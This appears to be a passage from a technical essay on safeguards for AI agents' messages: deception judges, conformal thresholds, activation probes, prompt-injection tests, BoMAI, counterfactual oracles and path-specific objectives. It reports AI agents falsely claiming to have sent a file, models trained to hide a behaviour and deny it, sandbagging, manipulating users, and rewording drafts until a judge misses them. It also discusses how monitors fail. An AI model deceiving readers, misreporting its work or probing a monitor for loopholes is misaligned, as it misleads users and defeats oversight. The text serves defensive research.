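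The driving experiment shows something similar on a small scale. With the reluctant driver, the guard learned to emphasize the danger of an obstacle and to put the recommended action in capital letters. Pandya and colleagues rewarded it for avoiding collisions, but the same method could presumably train it to persuade that driver for other purposes, such as selling insurance.

Keeping the reader model away from the agent helps, but an agent that can submit many drafts and see which ones pass will gradually learn what the model predicts. Bengio and colleagues list a related open problem, which is how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The company could limit the number of drafts and send repeated failures to a person.

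A defender might plausibly add that a shield's model of readers in general would give capable agents little new, because they already predict readers well. The argument is weaker for a model trained on years of one accountant's replies, which would also be worth stealing.

A shield could instead use a cruder model that lists what the accountant might do without estimating how likely each response is. Bajcsy and Fisac use a worst-case model of this sort. It would be less useful to a manipulator, but it would also make the shield block more honest emails. Letting more of them through requires information about what makes this accountant pay, which a manipulator would also want.

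### Guarantees for narrow domains

To the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model, and that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. That is right, but some strategies need far fewer assumptions than others. Their own ranking of world models puts having no model at the top, with a specification that holds in every possible world. A rule about permitted recipients comes close to this, because it holds whatever the recipients are like.

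They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show the world is predictable enough to model. This argument is less convincing for manipulation. A fraudster can send the same message to a thousand accountants without being able to predict how any of them will respond, and it only has to work on one. The shield has to be right about how the one accountant it protects would respond to every message the agent might send.

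Their best reply is that guarantees don't have to cover everything. They see value in narrow or partial solutions, such as a provable guarantee that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. A system can also combine rigorous models of its own engineering with weaker models of the people around it. Even Jilk, who thought certainty about general AI was impossible, accepted that limited verification can be useful in a narrow and regulated domain.

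Some messages belong to such domains. Suppose a clinic's agent sends appointment reminders from a fixed template, with the time copied from the calendar. The patient might come, cancel or ignore the reminder, and the clinic can plan for each response without predicting which she will choose. But if the agent can add its own sentence, it could write that her test results were fine and she doesn't need to come.

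## What can an imperfect judge of the text guarantee?

A shield could use a *judge* to check any sentence that the clinic's agent adds to a reminder. A judge is a classifier, often a language model, that estimates whether a text has some property, such as being deceptive. If the judge were always right, the shield could enforce a rule against deception exactly. Real judges sometimes make mistakes, so a company has to decide which kind of error it would rather have.

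The judge usually gives each message a score, and the shield blocks every message that scores at or above a threshold. Raising the threshold blocks fewer honest messages but lets more deceptive ones through.

### The best available trade-off

Suppose a judge's scores fall into three bands:

| Score | Share of deceptive messages | Share of honest messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.5% | 140 |
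| Medium | 20% | 1.5% | 13 |
| Low | 10% | 98% | 0.1 |

If the shield blocks only the high band, it misses 30% of deceptive messages and wrongly blocks 0.5% of honest ones. If it also blocks the medium band, it misses 10% and wrongly blocks 2%. To miss only 5%, it would also have to block a random half of the low band, which would bring the share of honest messages blocked to 51%.

Blocking the bands in order of their ratios is the best any rule can do with these scores. A rule that blocks fewer messages in the high band and more in the medium band has to block more honest messages to catch the same number of deceptive ones. Neyman and Pearson proved the general result in 1933, and it underlies Ray's theorem about the best trade-off a shield can achieve. Plotting the lowest rate of false blocks for each rate of misses gives the ROC curve.

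A better judge might detect something in the low band that this one missed, and in one of Ray's tests the average of three judges' scores ranked items slightly better than any single judge's scores. But if some deceptive messages in the low band are identical to honest ones, as with "Four tests passed", no judge can tell them apart by reading them.

### Fifty deceptive messages in 10,000

Now suppose that an agent sends 10,000 messages, of which 50 are deceptive, and the shield blocks the high and medium bands.

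| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 45 | 199 |
| Sent | 5 | 9,751 |

Only 18% of the messages the judge blocks are deceptive. It wrongly blocks 2% of honest messages, but honest messages are so common that they make up most of what it blocks. If 500 of the 10,000 messages were deceptive, the same judge would catch 450 and wrongly block 190, so 70% of the messages it blocked would be deceptive. A vendor's claim about how often its alarms are correct therefore means little unless the customer knows how common deception was in the vendor's test.

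The company would make 50 mistakes by letting every message through and 204 by using the judge. The judge is still worth using if a deceptive message does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as blocking an honest one. A fraudulent payment easily meets that condition, but a slightly overstated progress report may not. Blocking only the high band would catch 35 deceptive messages and block about 50 honest ones. Catching ten more deceptive messages would mean blocking about 149 more honest ones.

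The company could also have a person check flagged messages before they go out. Checking all 244 at three minutes each would take about 12 hours. The reviewer would find nothing wrong with four out of five of them, so they would probably stop reading carefully.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The example assumes that the company knows the judge's error rates. *Conformal calibration* is a statistical method for limiting the miss rate without knowing how the scores are distributed.

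Suppose the company has collected 99 messages that it knows to be deceptive. The judge scores them all, and the company sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If a new deceptive message is like the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100. The shield lets it through only if it ranks among the lowest ten, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%. In general, with n examples and a target miss rate δ, the threshold is the kth-lowest score, where

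```
k = (n + 1) × δ, rounded down.
```

If k is zero, the shield blocks everything, which satisfies the guarantee because it limits only misses, not false blocks. Avoiding this requires at least 99 examples for a target of 1%, and 999 for a target of 0.1%. If one message in 200 is deceptive, a company would have to label about 200,000 messages from its ordinary mail to find 999 examples.

A guarantee that covers a whole run requires more examples. To keep the chance of any deceptive message getting through in a run of 20 messages below 10%, the company could aim for 0.5% per message, which takes at least 199 examples. Ray shows that the company can avoid dividing the 10% target among messages by calibrating on whole runs, but then it needs labelled runs.

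The method's main assumption is exchangeability, which means that a future deceptive message is as likely to resemble one of the examples as the examples are to resemble each other. This can fail if the developer updates the agent's model, the agent starts writing to a different department, or a capable sender adapts its messages to the judge. Even when the assumption holds, the 10% is an average over the sets of examples the company might have collected, and an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too high.

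### Twenty-three judges

Ray tried this with 23 judges, including commercial and open models and a dedicated safety classifier. They rated 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle tasks such as email and banking. Ordinary user requests made up 97 of the instructions, and the other 35 were goals an attacker might plant in a document for the agent to find. The judges estimated how likely each instruction was to violate a policy, so the results concern policy violations in general, not deception.

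A common summary of such scores is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable item. Guessing gives 50%, and the three-band judge above would get 94%. Ray's judges had AUROCs from 66% to 86%, and larger models weren't consistently better judges.

The calibrated thresholds were disappointing. With a 5% target for the miss rate, every judge blocked everything, because the target requires at least 19 violations for calibration and Ray used only half of the 35 available at a time. With a 10% target, the model Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of ordinary requests. With a 20% target, it missed 13.8%, but the uncertainty range extended to 26.4%. Of the 92 combinations of judge and target that Ray tested, 24 blocked everything, and 42 others had too little data to show that the miss rate was below the target.

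Larger collections of violations would fix part of this. But Ray also points out that some of the attackers' goals look like things a user might ask for, and larger collections wouldn't fix that. Those judges saw only the instruction, which didn't show where it had come from.

### What the agent writes after a block

A judge's measured error rates apply to the messages an agent writes when nothing blocks it. Once a shield starts blocking messages, the agent may write different ones.

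Suppose the agent can submit up to five drafts of each message, and the judge has an independent 10% chance of missing each deceptive draft. The chance that at least one draft gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. About 20 of the 50 deceptive messages would then reach their readers instead of 5. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to beat the judge and only rewords whatever the shield rejects. If the agent instead corrected the report after a block, only the original five would get through.

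Ray proves that data collected without blocking can't always show what a system will do after a block. The proof uses two systems that behave identically, with identical scores, as long as the shield allows everything. After a block, one stops safely and the other may propose a new violation.

Ray also ran an agent on 949 tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions. Without a shield, the attack succeeded in 45 tasks. With a small model as the shield's judge, it succeeded in 4, but the shield blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In one group of 560 tasks, no attack succeeded even without the shield, but the shield still reduced completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

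In a repeat with 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this shield and 5 succeeded only with it. For a more lenient shield, the figures were 29 and 22. Some of these differences may be chance variation between runs, but Ray also found that a block can lead the agent to take different steps, in which another attack works. A company therefore needs to test its shield with blocking turned on.

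### Checking a message against the record

Judges that look for deception have a harder task than Ray's, although how hard depends on what they can see. A judge that sees only the text can do well on matters of public knowledge, since it may already know the truth, but it cannot check facts that only the sender knows.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) created an extreme case in which two models deny having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them has it. The denials look the same, so a judge that reads only the denials can't do better than guess.

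Questioning the sender is one way to get more text. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) does this by asking a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie and looking for patterns in its answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving report in *Did you lie?* (2026) that this method reached an AUROC of 76% on lies that models told to achieve a goal.

Records help more when a message describes the agent's own work. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on simulated everyday tasks under some kind of pressure, such as a corrupted file or a notice supposedly from management. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another created a text file with the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on the benchmark's ordinary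 measure of task completion.

A judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each report with a time-ordered record of what the agent had seen and done. Among the runs on which it reached a verdict, it classed 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and none of Claude Opus 5's as deceptive. It reached no clear verdict on 15% of GPT-6 Astra's runs. Of the 414 deceptive cases it could classify, 343 involved an explicit false claim and 69 involved concealing something the agent knew.

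Agents may really conceal things less often than they state falsehoods, but concealment is also harder to detect because the judge has to decide which facts the report should have mentioned. Zhang and colleagues had the judge vote three times on each run, which guards against random errors but not against a mistake the judge makes every time. The judge was also one of the nine models under test.

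### Looking inside the model

If the sender is a language model, a company may be able to examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, as well as its messages. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Researchers hope that activations differ when the model states something it has reason to think is false. In 2025, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues reported in *Caught in the Act* that probes could identify deceptive arguments with more than 90% accuracy in some models, but did no better than chance in the smallest ones.

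Hollinsworth and colleagues trained much larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts from a dataset in which half contain a known falsehood. For the two models that deny the same goal, a probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 99.5%, even after the researchers removed the models' written reasoning. In such cases, the argument from identical views no longer applies to a shield with access to the activations, because the activations differ between the two situations.

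They also tested probes on agents that had secretly received a second task. Their best probes had an AUROC of 98.7% on one benchmark, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read only the record of the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. When 1% of innocent steps set off an alarm, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a text judge on the same agent. The comparison is a little unfair to text judges, because the commercial ones refused many of the requests. Probes also cost far less to run.

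Other tests are less encouraging. Cooney and colleagues at AISI trained 13 models to hide some behaviour and deny it when asked. They tested two probes and a classifier based on the model's answers to follow-up questions. On models that had only been told to lie, the detectors' median accuracy was between 81% and 85%, where 50% is chance. On the trained models, it was between 50% and 65%. They also rechecked a well-known earlier probe, said to catch at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. After they corrected an error in setting its threshold, it caught 73.2%.

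Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested seven of the same trained models, plus one of their own, and reached AUROCs above 90% on five of the eight. That is probably real progress, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples, and a probe can rank them well even when its preset threshold is in the wrong place.

A probe trained on some kinds of lie may also fail on others. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested six types of probe on four kinds of lie and found average AUROCs between 41% and 48%, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on examples from the same test sets reached 93%, so the information was there but the original probes had learned the wrong features. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes designed for one type of deception were among the three best at detecting it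 in only 8 of 16 cases.

Zhang and colleagues' results show how misleading a good AUROC can be. They replayed other models' transcripts through a small open model and trained a probe on its activations. The probe had an AUROC of 97.9% for false claims, but how much it caught depended heavily on the threshold:

| False alarms, per innocent turn | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
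| 5% | 100% |

These percentages rest on only 37 deceptive runs. Runs averaged 16 turns, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn could mean an alarm in about 15% of innocent runs, if the alarms were independent. Because the activations came from a different model, the probe has no access to what the original agent computed and is another judge of the text and the record.

### Who decides which examples are deceptive?

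Every error rate in this section depends on correctly labelled examples. Whoever labels "Four tests passed" needs facts about the tests, the agent and the manager that the shield lacks, so the company can't get the labels from the messages alone.

Researchers deal with this by choosing cases where they can find out the truth. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for *knowing falsehoods*, statements the model believes are false. They count a model as believing something if the transcript clearly states it, if the model says it reliably when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if its training depended on it. They exclude statements that are true but misleading, so their probes aren't meant to catch the release email. Moustafa and colleagues began with outright fabrications for a similar reason. They write that the full truth is often inaccessible for omissions and exaggerations.

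Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that even apparently clear examples of deception are doubtful. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. A model told to play a liar may just be playing the part. A prompt may change what a model believes, so that a statement that looks like a lie is sincere.

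The company loses the same money whatever was going on inside the model, so it has good reason to label by outcome where it can. But the doubts still affect whether we can learn anything about unstaged lies from tests on staged ones, since the two may have little in common inside the model.

Cooney and colleagues describe a circularity. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already have some way of detecting the lie. Cooney and colleagues relied on the model's written reasoning. A judge that could read this reasoning scored 82% on their trained models, but they acknowledge that the way they chose examples favoured this judge.

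The same problem makes failures hard to interpret. One of the trained models deliberately does badly on mathematics questions and denies it, and Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of only 63% on its denials. They suspect that the model didn't know about its own behaviour when it answered. Once the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose to 93%. Their explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a low score can result from wrong labels instead of a faulty probe.

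*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how to repair probes that have stopped working, but the repair requires labelled examples of deception. A company has no such examples from its own agent if that agent has never been caught deceiving.

Small labelling errors also matter when deception is rare. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, judging by another language model's verdicts. That rate is low for a training set in which half the examples are deceptive. But if a labeller wrongly marked 0.74% of the honest messages in the earlier example as deceptive, about 74 honest messages would be added to the 50 deceptive ones. The company would then be calibrating its threshold on "known deceptive" messages of which more than half were honest.

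### A measured error rate

The shield on the water tank came with a proof about every possible run. A judge can at best come with a test result, such as "In March, people with access to the test logs found 50 deceptive messages by this agent, and the judge missed five." With only 50 examples, five misses are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

Ray recommends reporting the figure with its conditions: the rule, what the judge could see, the rates of misses and false blocks at the chosen threshold, whether the agent notices when the shield blocks it, and where the calibration examples came from. A company should expect to measure again when any of these changes. Such a figure can help a company decide whether a judge reduces total losses across thousands of routine messages.

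A 10% miss rate is much less useful for a single high-stakes message, because it is an average over different kinds of deception. If the five missed messages were the only five about changed bank details, the judge missed every message that could have led the accountant to pay a fraudster.

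## Can the agent's incentive to influence its readers be removed?

A judge has to catch a misleading message after the agent has found a reason to write it. One could instead design the agent so that it gains nothing from what its readers believe or do. It would then have no incentive to influence them, in the sense of Carroll and colleagues' incentive axis.

Removing an agent's incentive to influence its readers doesn't remove its influence on them. When a forecasting program that is scored only on accuracy predicts rain, people still cancel their picnics. The program gains nothing from the cancellations, so it has no reason to forecast rain in order to empty the park. Such an agent can be much safer than a manipulative one and still do harm by accident.

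### A planner in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed an agent that gains nothing from any effect its words have outside one room. They introduced this agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and developed the design further in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). BoMAI is based on AIXI and, like AIXI, is a mathematical ideal that nobody could run. They mainly wanted to rule out a disaster in which a very capable agent takes control of people to control its own reward.

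BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI displays a text of limited length on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If he presses the button for the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets no reward for any remaining steps. There is also a time limit. The proposed room is a glass chamber inside two concrete shells with near-vacuums around them, and the operator types by blocking laser beams so that he never touches the hardware.

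BoMAI chooses its texts to maximize the reward of the current episode and gives later episodes no weight. In simplified form, the causal diagram is:

```
While the door is shut:   text → operator → rewards of this episode
After it opens:           operator → outside world → later episodes
```

BoMAI's texts can affect the outside world, because the operator eventually leaves and may act on what he has read. But by then the rewards of that episode are final, and those are the only rewards BoMAI is trying to increase. A text can't raise them through its effects on the outside world, so BoMAI would gain nothing from controlling a bank next week.

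### What the theorem claims

Even with a favourable diagram, BoMAI has to learn how its world works and could learn something false. It plans each episode with the world model that is most probable at the start. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the texts instead, and BoMAI learns from the results. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of a mentor-led episode falls to zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the true environment is among BoMAI's candidate models.

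Suppose one candidate model treats the reward as the number the operator enters, and another treats it as the number in a certain memory cell. The two make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory. But under the second model, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator so that, after he leaves, he starts a process that changes the memory cell. Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the episode's texts caused.

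The design favours benign models by penalizing memory. Each model's initial weight includes a factor βˢ, where s is the memory the model uses during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, ten extra cells of memory divide that factor by ten billion. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to use memory to track those events during the episode, whereas a benign model can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and work out later what happened there.

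The theorem assumes that this always costs memory. More exactly, every model that predicts BoMAI's experience accurately enough and isn't benign must use more memory than the true model does. It follows that

```
lim  P(from some episode on, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) = 1
β→0
```

A severe enough penalty brings the probability that BoMAI eventually has no ambitions outside the room as close to 1 as desired. The theorem doesn't specify how severe the penalty must be or how many episodes must pass first. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues offer an informal argument, which they call "hand-waving". They expect that well before BoMAI knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, it will learn that opening the door ends its rewards.

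The evidence for the memory assumption is thin, and Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter. They found that, across ten simulated control tasks, successful programs for tasks with more variables tended to use wider neural networks. But the programs for two walking tasks, each with 24 variables, had layers of 400 and 1,600 units, so width must depend on something besides the number of variables. A better test, which they name as the next step, would compare one world with a larger world that contains it.

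### The operator is still a reader

The design still gives BoMAI a strong incentive to influence one person, the operator. He decides the reward, so BoMAI does best by writing whatever makes him enter a high number. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this rewards convincing solutions, and that it rewards correct ones only as far as he can recognize them. Wen and colleagues' models were also rewarded before anyone acted on their answers, and they learned to convince people of wrong ones.

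Cohen and colleagues reply that deceiving the operator isn't a dangerous failure, so people can keep adjusting the system until it works. If a solution turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team can ask BoMAI for another and, in a later episode, for the best argument that the new one will fail. This is a reasonable answer to someone who fears an AI takeover, but it would reassure a company less if the operator walked out, paid a fraudulent invoice and learned of the mistake a month later.

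They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten a disaster outside unless it gets full reward, and it would have no reason to call it off afterwards. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. That works if he recognizes the threat and can do without the episode's results. It doesn't cover a false claim that a danger already exists, such as a gas leak that BoMAI offers to explain in return for full reward.

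The 2021 paper adds two variants meant to produce correct answers. In one, two agents in the sealed room argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. The hope is that a clever opponent will usually expose a false argument. At the end of an episode in the other variant, the operator reads a description of some event and enters his probability p that it will happen. The agent's score is log(p) if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The agent predicts the outcome from a record of past events and treats that record as something its texts can't change, so it has no reason to rig the event.

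This score would penalize the omission in the release email. If the agent reports only the four passes and the manager enters 96% instead of the 0.05% that all ten results support, the agent's expected score is roughly −3 (with natural logarithms). Reporting all ten results would bring it to almost zero. The agent therefore has an incentive to influence its reader, but towards accurate beliefs. It still needs the sealed room, because Cohen and colleagues point out that it would otherwise gain by replacing the operator with a better predictor.

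### Answers that earn nothing when people read them

In AI safety, an *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, pessimistically assume that at least one of an oracle's possible answers would lead readers to release it. They then design the rewards so that the oracle has no incentive to give such an answer.

Most of the time, their *counterfactual oracle* shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read its answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is

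```
R = I · S(F, o)
```

where o is the answer, F is the true value, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best answer on average is the expected value of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is one such rule.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a company whose profit depends partly on what the oracle predicts. The company will earn 6 if nobody sees a forecast. If people read a forecast of o, it will earn 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o, because investors and customers respond to the forecast. The table compares two forecasts.

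| Forecast | Profit if people read it | Squared-error score if people read it | Profit after an erasure | Squared-error score after an erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | −3.24 | 6 | 0 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 6 | −20.25 |

An ordinary oracle scored on its published forecasts would forecast 10.5, which comes true because the oracle said it. The counterfactual oracle gets no reward for published forecasts, whatever their effect on the company. If forecasts are erased 1% of the time, a forecast of 10.5 has an expected reward of 0.01 × −20.25, or about −0.2, and a forecast of 6 has an expected reward of zero. The oracle therefore forecasts 6. A forecast's effect on the profit doesn't change the oracle's expected reward, because only erased forecasts are scored and nobody reads those.

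This removes the incentive that remains in BoMAI, because no reader decides the oracle's reward. But the conditions are strict. It must be impossible to fool the automatic scoring system. After an erasure, people must also not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer.

When Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on 26 imaginary companies, its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, so an investor who wants to know the actual profit gets the wrong number. The same feature is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because somebody acted on them. It also describes a version in which erasures occur only in the oracle's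 planning model.

### Paths through the reader

BoMAI's design and the counterfactual oracle each cut a causal path between the agent's text and its reward. A general way to look for such paths is to draw a *causal influence diagram*, which uses arrows to show how an agent's decision, its reward and other variables affect one another. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a program that recommends posts. Its designers want it to earn clicks by matching posts to a user's interests, not by polarizing her so that her clicks become more predictable.

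```
posts → clicks
posts → opinions → clicks
```

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X, such as the user's opinions, if its reward depends on what its decision does to X. To test for one, take a policy that maximizes expected reward, and imagine changing X alone to the value it would have had under another decision d. Call the resulting reward U with X_d, and the original reward U. The incentive exists if, for every such policy, there are some observations and some d for which

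```
E[U with X_d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]
```

A diagram allows an incentive to influence X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward, so designers can check for it before training. The agent must also be able to affect X. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) note in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that an earlier definition gave a chess program an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if the program could not cause this.

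A control incentive is similar to an intention to influence, but not the same. Judging by the definitions in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), the incentive is a fact about all the best policies for an objective, while the intention is a fact about one policy compared with an alternative.

If a release-testing agent earns reward whenever a release ships, its causal diagram contains the chain email → manager's belief → shipping → reward, which allows an incentive to influence the manager's belief. If the reward instead comes from a program that compares the email with the test log, no chain from the email to the reward passes through her belief.

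Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show how to remove a chosen path from an agent's objective without changing the world. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage deliberately, as people's political beliefs may be. The designers pick a default action, and the agent evaluates each possible action as if the delicate part were in the state the default would have produced.

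Suppose the fitness app's agent can answer a request to cancel in two ways. If it sends a plain confirmation, 10% of customers stay, and if it sends the message about the coach, 40% stay because they feel guilty. A year of the app costs €120. The designers treat guilt as delicate and the plain confirmation as the default.

| Reply | Expected fee, ordinary objective | Expected fee, path-specific objective |
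|---|---|---|
| Plain confirmation | €12 | €12 |
| Message about the coach | €48 | €12 |

The path-specific objective ignores the extra guilt, so the agent no longer gains from causing it.

Farquhar and colleagues give an example of how a path-specific agent responds to a person's existing state. An agent is trying to reach ice cream before it melts. It earns a reward of 1 by the long route and 10 by the short route, but a man is standing on the short route, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and gets 10. The path-specific agent plans as if he will stay where he is, so it takes the long route. If he has already fallen in by accident, it takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues say this is often what people want, because the agent still responds to changes in the world. It is more worrying with readers, because an agent that won't make a customer feel guilty may still charge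 customers who already feel guilty.

### Harm that nobody aimed at

Both replies in the fitness example score €12, so the agent has no reason to avoid the manipulative one. If the company also gave the agent a small bonus for a warm tone, it would send the message about the coach, and 40% of customers would stay, the same share as before.

Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed this drift in preferences but did not stop it. The training caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and took less than 15% longer. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate program often shows people the same topic, which strengthens their interest in it whether or not the program is rewarded for that.

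Their method therefore needs the delicate part of the world to be *stable*, meaning that actions with some other aim are unlikely to damage it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions. They acknowledge that stability is hard to prove, and that it could fail if the articles that interest a user most are also the ones that radicalize him. The three-week experiment on flattering AI suggests that some attitudes are not very stable, because the AI put its users off other people without being asked to.

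BoMAI's indifference to the outside world has the same drawback. Suppose the operator asks for a cheap cleaning product, and BoMAI writes a recipe that impresses him but gives off poisonous fumes when he uses it at home. BoMAI had no incentive to poison him, but leaving out the warning did not reduce its reward. The counterfactual oracle's forecast of 6 raises the company's profit to 7.8, and a sincere forecast that a bank is in trouble could start a bank run.

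### Agents that don't pursue the stated objective

BoMAI displays the text with the highest expected reward in its model, so its behaviour exactly matches its objective. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that their oracle maximizes reward perfectly. Carey and colleagues predict behaviour by assuming that an agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals, and they acknowledge that these predictions are imperfect.

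An agent built on a language model learned much of its behaviour from human writing before it received any reward. If imitation explains the attack on Shambaugh, removing any benefit from winning over maintainers would not have prevented it. Path-specific training wouldn't necessarily correct such a habit either. The two replies would be worth €12 each, so the fitness agent would have no reason to drop a guilt trip it had learned elsewhere. To discourage the message, a developer would have to penalize it, and would need a judge to recognize it.

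The counterfactual oracle gets no feedback on the answers people read, so training would not correct an oracle that answered carefully when it expected an erasure and carelessly otherwise. To prevent this, developers would have to make erasures unpredictable.

Removing the incentive to influence readers should still help somewhat with learned agents. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to manipulate those users. A model that gained nothing from users' approval would at least not have learned manipulation that way.

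### The usefulness that is lost

BoMAI can't send an email, because its output leaves the room only when the operator does. A counterfactual oracle can answer only questions whose answers a program can check later. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that if people ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must test the treatment whenever the oracle's answer is erased unread. A company that asked whether a release was good would sometimes have to ship it without seeing the answer.

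Path-specific objectives look more flexible, but they are hard to apply to messages. Cutting every path through the manager would leave an agent that cares whether the release succeeds with no reason to prefer one email to another. Similarly, in one game, Sahbane and colleagues' signaller learned nothing useful without influence over its target.

The designers could cut only some of the paths, for example by treating the manager's fear and her liking for the agent as delicate, but not her beliefs about the release. That would remove the agent's incentive to frighten or flatter her. It would not remove the incentive to mislead her with "Four tests passed", because that message works through the same beliefs that an honest report would inform. The method therefore works better against manipulation than against deception.

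Farquhar and colleagues list further difficulties. Somebody has to draw the diagram, and the right diagram isn't always clear. If a customer is thinking of leaving, for example, it is unclear whether a discount changes her wish to stay or only how she acts on it. Psychological states are hard to observe, and deciding which ones count as delicate is an ethical choice. Experiments can't in general identify how much influence flows along one path, except for effects over a single step, although a simulation can. One simpler version learns a model of a user's preferences, freezes it, and rewards the agent according to the frozen model, so the agent gains nothing by changing the user's real preferences.

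A company can remove one of its release-testing agent's incentives to influence readers without using a formal shield. It can score the agent's reports against the test log and leave both the manager's ratings and what happens to the release out of the agent's training. But most companies get the underlying model from a developer, who has probably already trained it on people's ratings.

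## What can be enforced around a message without judging its meaning?

Whatever incentives an agent's training has left it with, it can't mislead people it can't write to. A shield can enforce a list of permitted recipients exactly, because each email's address is in its view. It can do the same for several other rules about the circumstances in which an agent writes, and nobody has to decide whether a particular text is deceptive. Each rule reduces some harms and leaves some deceptions possible:

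| Rule | Harm it reduces | Deception it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Approved recipients only | Leaks to strangers, and fraud or harassment aimed at outsiders | Misleading anyone on the list |
| A limit on messages per day | Mass persuasion, and repeated attempts until one works | One misleading email to the right person |
| A notice that an AI wrote the message | Impersonation of people | False claims that an AI makes openly |
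| Fixed templates or a menu of replies | Threats, guilt trips and invented details | Choosing the wrong reply |
| Complete records attached to each report | Selective accounts of the agent's own work | Misleading comments on the records, and claims about anything outside them |
| Limits on where information may flow | Leaks, and messages that outsiders have steered | Lies that use no protected information |

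### Recipients, limits and labels

A list of allowed recipients protects strangers from an agent's messages better than it protects colleagues. It stops the agent from mailing customer records to a competitor, but the company has to list the people the agent works with, including the accountant who can make payments and the manager who can ship a release.

A daily limit on messages matters most for tricks that seldom work. Suppose a fraudulent email has a 1% chance of working on any one reader. An agent that can send 1,000 of them in a day will almost certainly succeed at least once, but a limit of 20 lowers that chance to about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). The limit does little to stop a single fraudulent email from deceiving a reader who trusts the agent.

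The shield should add the notice that an AI wrote the message, because an agent could leave it out. If every account had carried such a notice, the fake supporters in AISI's test would not have passed for people. An AI can still invoke a person's authority by writing "Anna in procurement has already checked this." Readers may also give the notice little weight, as the labels in the book experiment suggest.

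### A menu of eight replies

A stricter shield lets the agent choose only from a fixed menu. One *bit* is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives, and n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ alternatives. A menu of eight replies therefore carries at most

```
log₂ 8 = 3 bits
```

per message, and less if the agent uses some replies more often than others. An email of 2,000 characters, with 100 possible characters in each place, can carry about 13,300 bits.

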